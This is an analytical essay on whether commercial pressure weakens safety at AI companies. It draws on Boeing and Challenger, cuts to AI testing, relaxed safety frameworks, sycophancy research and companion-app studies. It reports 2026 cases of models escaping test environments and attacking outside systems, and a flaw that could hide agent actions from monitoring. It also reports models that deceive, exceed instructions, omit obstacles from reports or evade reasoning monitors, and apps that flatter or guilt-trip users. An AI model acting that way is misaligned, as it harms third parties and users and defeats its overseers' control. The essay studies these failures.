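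Managers then keep reminding everyone of the target. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that leaders of the 737 MAX programme had a countdown clock in their conference room, and that Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options for keeping to schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to lower costs. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to a deadline for the space station.

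People who object then have to prove that there is a danger, often without the data they would need. Thiokol's engineers had no data from launches at such low temperatures, and doctors who worried about Vioxx had no large placebo trial. After a test flight in 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague said he didn't think so, but added that a pilot who fought the software could end up with the plane badly out of trim. Something very similar happened in both crashes. After the first crash, the FAA said it did not have the data to justify grounding the plane.

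Warnings also fail to reach the people who could act on them. NASA's most senior officials approved Challenger's launch without hearing that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Boeing's chief project engineer told investigators that when he approved the redesign of MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly, and he did not know how the simulator test had gone.

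Warnings are even less likely to reach outsiders when the company employs the people responsible for passing them on. The FAA let some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One of these employees agreed to postpone repairing a warning light that did not work on more than 80% of the 737 MAX fleet. Boeing did not tell airlines or the FAA about the fault until after the first crash, more than a year later. AI developers also decide much of what outsiders learn about their safety tests.

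None of these steps requires anyone to want an unsafe product. A manager can set a reasonable deadline, an engineer can drop a concern she cannot prove, and a supervisor can leave that concern out of a summary because it seems settled. Deliberate deception can make things worse, as it did at Boeing.

### The problem with studying disasters

Investigators choose these cases because they ended badly. If nine in ten large engineering projects have a tight deadline, and deadlines make no difference to safety, about nine in ten disasters will still follow a tight deadline. Someone who studies only the disasters might therefore blame the deadlines.

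Engineers and managers made the same error before Challenger's launch. They looked only at the seven earlier flights with damaged O-rings. Four had been cold and three warm, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission included the flights without damage and found evidence that cold was dangerous. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

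Hindsight adds to the problem. In 600,000 pages of records from almost any large company, an investigator could find a worried engineer and a dismissive reply. Most such worries come to nothing, and nobody publishes those. Stories of companies that behaved well are also chosen for how they turned out. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982 after someone poisoned some of them, and business schools still teach the case because the brand recovered.

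Case studies are better at showing how something happened than how often it happens. The minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting are good evidence that the training goal affected how employees described MCAS, but they cannot show how many companies under the same pressure would have described a similar system honestly. To learn that, researchers would need similar records from projects that ended well, which companies have little reason to release. The studies of airlines, mines and nursing homes avoid this problem because they include companies that had no accidents. The Cochrane review partly avoids it because it covers studies with both good and bad results, but it can miss studies that sponsors never published.

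## What have AI companies done when safety and revenue conflicted?

Evidence about safety decisions at the leading AI companies comes mostly from leaks, published policies and company announcements, because nobody outside the companies has records like the ones Congress obtained from Boeing. It is therefore easier to tell what the companies changed than why they changed it.

A company may have had other reasons for a decision that saved it money, such as better testing tools or a change in politics. Restraint needs the same scrutiny, because a company may hold back a product that customers would have disliked anyway and then present this as a sacrifice for safety.

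### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to look for dangers in a new model from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and sometimes less than a week for later models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

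OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is plausible for tests that consist of thousands of fixed questions, which a computer can mark overnight, but less convincing for dangers nobody has thought to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The comparison with GPT-4 may still exaggerate the cut, because OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making that model safer, which involves more than testing.

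Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the report. A spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework, but the framework sets no minimum testing time. A former employee told the newsletter that even people inside the company found it hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept those promises.

The reports make it likely that OpenAI shortened its testing, but they don't show that this made its models more dangerous. In the same month, the company withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. That update had passed its tests, so more days of the same tests might not have prevented its release.

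The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The reported commercial motive was to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public. But specialists may judge biological risks better than a general team could, and nobody has shown that the assessments got worse.

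### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to allow the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

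OpenAI has a commercial stake in the exception, because customers may leave a company whose model refuses requests that a rival's model accepts. The exception also has a reason unrelated to money. If every criminal who wants help can get it from another company's model, OpenAI prevents no crimes by refusing. But if half of them would not find or trust the other model, refusing still prevents half of the crimes. The exception is therefore safest when OpenAI can measure how easily people switch. Without such evidence, one careless company could give all the others a reason to become less careful.

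Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same update dropped mass manipulation and disinformation from the list of critical risks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as limits on how customers may use its models. Those rules may be better suited to a harm that builds up over many conversations, but they apply after a model is released, so the risk of persuasion no longer gives OpenAI a reason to delay a release.

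Anthropic had included a similar exception for rivals in its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024. The first version of that policy, from 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company said it would instead publish a roadmap for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

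Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on would not make the world safer. It also said that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that it could not meet some of the highest security standards without outside help. These reasons are partly political and technical, but a pause would also have been extremely expensive for Anthropic, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that could switch to a rival.

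The formal models give the argument about rivals some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, which is close to the rule Anthropic adopted. Gan's model is less favourable to Anthropic, because one company that slows down alone still lowers the risk somewhat. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that slowing down alone is less effective than the claim that it is useless. The new rule also calls for a pause when pausing would hurt the company least, since a company with a large lead can stop for a while and still be ahead.

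Anthropic itself says competition was part of the cause, but its account doesn't settle whether the profit motive was involved. A nonprofit that wanted to influence how AI develops might also have refused to fall behind.

### Safety reports that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. The company had voluntarily committed to governments in 2023 and 2024 that it would publish this kind of information. According to Maxwell Zeff's article *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google said that the March version was experimental and that it had already tested the model. A manager also said Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry.

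xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report and published a model card in August. It had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework. An adviser to the company said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, so the missing report does not prove that the tests were missing too. But nobody outside could check them while the public was already using the model.

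Inexperience could explain part of xAI's delay, since the company was only two years old, but it cannot explain Google's. Google was also one of the most profitable companies in the world, so it could afford to write a report. Competition to release models quickly is a more likely commercial cause than pressure to make a profit. Delaying a report saves time with little downside because a company can start selling the model without it, whereas a late test might reveal a reason not to sell.

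### Pauses after models escaped

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked one kind of work at a time before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

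OpenAI paused in August not only because of the attack but also because it had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began giving selected customers access two days later, so the pause did not keep Astra off the market for long.

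OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. Even the higher figure is less than four hours of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. The continuing cost of monitoring may matter more. OpenAI estimates that it spends about another $20 on checking what the models do for every $100 of computing it monitors.

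The new safeguards did not prevent a second escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Based on reported figures for that quarter, OpenAI's total operating costs averaged about $2.5 billion every 11 days. Idle staff and computers must have cost well below that, because the company kept serving customers. The delay to future products could have cost more, but no public figure exists.

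The pauses were short, but some changes made during them remain. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access, and it requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for the next step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow the company's releases. IT之家 reported that a central control system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

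These measures still had gaps. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then closed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

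Anthropic's pauses also followed break-ins by its models. In July it disclosed that they had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post from the end of August, says it halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of another model's training so it could strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic has not said what any of this cost.

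Both companies had selfish reasons to act once their models had broken into other people's computers. They could face lawsuits, government investigations and customers who no longer trusted them with sensitive data. The pauses are good evidence that such threats can make a company stop, but weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

OpenAI has since promised to slow or stop development if it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but it decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

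### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company acting before a release caused harm. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model scored poorly on tests of whether it behaves as intended, and was more likely than earlier models to deceive people or exceed its instructions.

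OpenAI gave up some revenue, though probably not much. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved model, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release one. They could buy the original GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1. It told reporters that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A business that lets a model edit its accounts would want it to do both. Canceling the model may therefore have served both safety and revenue, so the case provides little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was popular with customers but dangerous to other people.

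GPT-6.2, the successor, still had some problems of this kind. According to its official safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's standards were strict enough to stop GPT-6.1, but they did not require its replacement to at least match GPT-6 Astra in every respect.

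Other features of the release are harder to explain by commercial interest. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened its limits on cybersecurity help and admitted that they hinder some legitimate research. The new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for security work that OpenAI permits. That directly hurts paying customers, while much of the benefit goes to people whom hackers might otherwise attack. Fear of liability could still have contributed to the tighter limits, because in one internal test GPT-6.2 Astra exploited known browser flaws to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

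OpenAI cut the price for developers by 20% at the same time and launched days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The timing is consistent with a race for customers, but also with OpenAI having just finished its safety work, so the date alone doesn't show why it launched then.

Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company should not make such a decision alone. The objection holds even if OpenAI chose correctly, because the public has no assurance that it will make the same choice when it would cost the company more.

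### Promises to slow down together

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but added that this did not mean halting training, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

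Accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and Anthropic left slowing down to a collective agreement. A sincere company would do this in a stag hunt, where restraint is worthwhile only if others join. A company that merely wanted to look responsible could do the same, since it would lose nothing if the agreement never came. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" in an essay on 22 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that neither company had announced a general halt to releases by then. OpenAI released another version of GPT-6.2 the day after Pachocki's essay.

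*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between what the models can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some thought the companies should stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first. The sources spoke anonymously, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Anthropic replied that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost, but that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company. The escapes in July and September support the second point. An unreleased model can also be commercially valuable because it speeds up its developer's research.

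On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint promise that includes some of these ideas. It covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

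The Accord could still reveal some differences between the companies if the auditors publish their findings. It does not limit the pace of development, which Amodei asked the industry to coordinate. Each company can also legally release a model that its auditor considers unsafe. Some developers, including those in China, did not sign the Accord.

The public also knows little about what companies show the government. Federal review of frontier models takes place through a separate voluntary process that supports a June 2026 executive order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained in September that the process's terms were confidential. Confidentiality may protect trade secrets or details useful to attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the review ever delays a profitable release.

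### What companies choose to study and publish

Commercial incentives may also affect which dangers companies investigate. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial advice, or invented facts.

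The researchers argue that companies have little reason to publish findings that could put off customers or attract regulators. But the figure was only 6% even for universities, which have no products to protect. Even if commercial incentives explained the whole two-point gap between companies and universities, that would not explain the general neglect. Companies' incentives could still contribute to the universities' low figure, because outside researchers need data on how people use the products, and the companies control that data. Privacy is another reason to withhold it, particularly when people have discussed their health or finances with a chatbot.

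The method probably misses some relevant work. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini model to sort the papers and searched titles and abstracts for words linked to the high-stakes topics. They left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which often contain tests for invented facts and harmful advice. Papers on safety in general made up a larger share of the companies' research than of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and making them follow instructions before release, which also helps make a product people will buy.

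The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, publishes a regular index in which independent experts grade AI companies in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten human survival.

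The experts rely mainly on public documents and a questionnaire, so a company can lose marks for good work that it keeps private. Google DeepMind made this complaint about an earlier edition. A well-written policy can also earn marks that the company's later conduct doesn't justify. The institute has called for a halt to some AI development, so its choice of questions is worth examining, even though outside experts give the grades.

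*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, measures only whether companies disclose 100 kinds of information, on topics such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That fall somewhat overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers also revised the questions and the group of companies. Companies get credit for disclosure whether or not the information is reassuring, so a company could score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

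IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney both scored 14. All three sell AI for profit, so the profit motive alone cannot explain the gap. IBM sells mainly to large businesses, which may ask where a model's training data came from before they sign a contract. As with Tsoy's travel agencies, customers who are harmed by a problem can make it profitable for the supplier to address it.

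### How to tell whether money was the cause

If commercial incentives drive a decision, it should change when the money at stake changes. To check this for testing times, researchers would need to know when each model was ready, which tests the company planned, which it dropped, and when rivals launched theirs. If faster tools explain the shorter tests, testing time should have fallen steadily as the tools improved. If competition explains them, the shortest tests should come just before or after a rival's launch. Shorter tests when a company badly needed cash, even with no rival close, would point to profit pressure.

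If several American companies relax their safety rules soon after a government drops a planned regulation, including companies with plenty of cash and no launch approaching, politics would be a better explanation than any one company's finances. The two causes can also work together, because a company might cut safety for commercial reasons only after the government makes that possible.

Anthropic said it abandoned its pledge because it could not sensibly pause while others raced on. A law or enforceable agreement that made its rivals pause too would test that explanation. If the explanation is true, Anthropic should then be willing to restore the pledge. A company whose real concern was lost revenue would be more likely to find another objection, because a pause would delay income from its next model even if every developer stopped.

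## Does earning money from users' attention make AI products less safe?

A chatbot company usually earns more when people keep coming back. Advertisers pay to reach them, and subscribers renew a service they like. If people return to a chatbot because it flatters them or makes them feel guilty about leaving, the company profits from something that may harm them.

### How approval becomes training

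Developers also use reinforcement learning to shape how a model talks to people, by making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Suppose someone asks a model about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If accuracy and approval count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, as it does whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result, known as sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

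User approval can matter again when the company decides what to release. In an A/B test, the company gives some users the new version, keeps others on the old one, and compares the two groups' ratings and usage.

A company can also optimize its product directly for return visits. Researchers at Chai, which runs a companion app, reported in 2023 that they used a second model to pick the replies most likely to keep people talking. Conversations with new users became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. These figures show that the method increased engagement, but they don't show that it harmed users, since a longer conversation may be a better one.

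### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the problem. The update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked helpful on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

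The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and were researching emotional reliance on the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

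Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but someone who depends on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for years. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

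By OpenAI's own account, relying on users' approval misled it both in training the update and in deciding to release it. The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of money, because a nonprofit that trained on the same user feedback could have made the same mistake, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days once it saw how people were reacting. But this flattery was blatant, and OpenAI might have left a milder form in place.

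### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. In another test, which used statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

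The researchers had chosen Reddit posts that the forum condemned, so people's approval rate for those posts was zero, but the result held when they used other people's judgments instead. In the other tests, the main figures exclude replies that took no clear side, and the median model took a clear side on only 885 of 3,027 advice questions. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also counted the replies in other ways, and almost all the models still approved more often than people did.

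The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

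In the other two experiments, people read a single reply about a dispute they imagined being in. Those who learned that the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a human had written it, but it affected both groups' judgment equally.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of flattery, because the flattery that harms users also brings them back. Their experiments support this only in part. They compared flattery with the answers of a model instructed to judge the user's conduct unacceptable, so we don't know whether people would prefer flattery to a fair and tactful answer. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did. The reaction to the GPT-4o update suggests that people can like flattery in a short trial and dislike it after a few days.

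### Apps that try to keep users from leaving

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance because it appealed to the user's guilt or hinted at a secret.

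| App | Carried ads | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras. Its result shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave this way, but we can't tell from one app whether its purpose, legal form or way of earning money made the difference. Some of the other apps also let users create characters, so a clingy reply may come from a character that someone wrote to be clingy.

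To see whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds. The people who stayed were curious, or angry when the companion used some other tactics, but they were not enjoying themselves more.

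A further experiment asked 1,137 people how they would react to an app that sent such messages. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using it averaged 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and forbade them to leave, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, the average was 43, not statistically different from the neutral goodbye. A company worried about its reputation would therefore have reason to drop the forceful messages but not the hints, which kept people longest.

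### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in its court response that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

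The Raines sued in San Francisco's state court, which now handles a group of similar suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more in October 2026. One concerns a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note that many of their claims resemble those that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled in August.

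The claims in these lawsuits are still allegations. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit to proceed over the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The judge decided only that the suit could proceed alongside a related one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that late in 2026 the families in San Francisco still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reported that in November, in separate suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about threats.

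Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after allegedly following a schedule from GPT-4o for stopping her medication. In a lawsuit, her parents argue that OpenAI firmly forbids its models to reproduce copyrighted text but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If they are right, liability could explain the difference, because publishers have lawyers and watch for copying, while a patient's family may never learn what a chatbot told her. But medical questions also vary far more than requests to copy a book, so a firm rule would block some useful answers.

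The lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would die even if ChatGPT had no effect, and it may have helped others to survive. A jury could also find the product defective without deciding whether OpenAI had designed it to hold people's attention. Internal documents disclosed in court may be better evidence of the motive than the verdicts.

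### Meta's chatbot rules and ads in ChatGPT

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which staff from the company's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

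The document shows what Meta permitted but not why. Reuters also cited unnamed sources who said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If true, this would connect the rules to a wish for more engagement, but the sources' account is much weaker evidence than the document.

OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, almost ten months after the GPT-4o update, so income from ads cannot explain that episode. When OpenAI announced the ads, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in the app. Outsiders can check the first promise by asking the same question with and without ads, but they cannot easily check the second because only OpenAI knows what it rewards in training.

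### Is the business model to blame?

Flattery may come from the training method, however the company makes money. Researchers led by Ethan Perez at Anthropic found in 2022 that models tended to repeat users' opinions even before any reinforcement learning. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, found that people judging answers sometimes preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones. A company that trains on such judgments will get some flattery even if it has no advertisers and doesn't care how long people use its product.

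The results from Cheng and colleagues also support this. Seven of the 11 models they tested were open-weight, including models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Anyone can run these without the developer earning anything from the conversation, yet flattery was widespread among them too. Claude also appears among the preprint's examples of flattery, although Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and carries no ads.

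How a company earns money could still make the problem better or worse. Suppose each message costs a company 1 cent in computing and brings in 2 cents from ads. A user who sends 500 extra messages a month then adds $5 to its profit. If the same user pays a flat $20 subscription and sees no ads, those messages cost the company $5.

That seems to favour subscriptions, but subscription revenue depends on renewals. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber pays for 10 months, or $200 in total. If flattery raises the renewal rate to 92%, the average subscriber pays for 12.5 months, or $250. OpenAI may have faced this incentive in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, GPT-5. Many users complained that they missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers and kept it in the consumer app until February 2026.

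Business customers have more reason to want accuracy if they bear the cost of a model's mistakes, as Tsoy's travel agencies do. But a business that runs a companion app may want its supplier's model to be as clingy as possible.

### What comparison would settle it?

To test whether advertising makes models more flattering, a study could give OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the same hidden set of questions at every release, starting before OpenAI's ads began in February 2026, and compare how much each company's models changed. This would be better than comparing only their current models, because the companies differ in much more than how they make money. If advertising increases flattery, OpenAI's models should have become more flattering relative to Anthropic's after the ads began. If the training method is responsible, flattery should rise and fall with the weight each company gives to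 users' ratings, whether or not it sells ads.

The study would need several companies of each kind, since one new training technique at OpenAI could produce the same pattern as the ads. The companies would also need to disclose which signals they train on, including whether they use return visits. OpenAI could run a cleaner test by itself by randomly showing ads to some free users and not others, training a separate version of the same model on each group's feedback, and having outsiders measure which version flatters users more.

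## Do special company structures protect safety from investors?

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors choose its chief executive. Investors who want faster releases can therefore replace leaders who resist. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given much of that power to people who are meant to put the company's mission first.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled this company and owed its duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote on the board, and the first of them could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

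The cap did little to weaken ordinary profit pressure. Someone who invested $10 million would still gain from higher profits until the investment had returned $1 billion. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor was the stronger protection.

The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

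OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers and its staff could continue their work elsewhere, so Microsoft had influence without a vote. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. Many may simply have trusted him more than a board that would not explain its decision.

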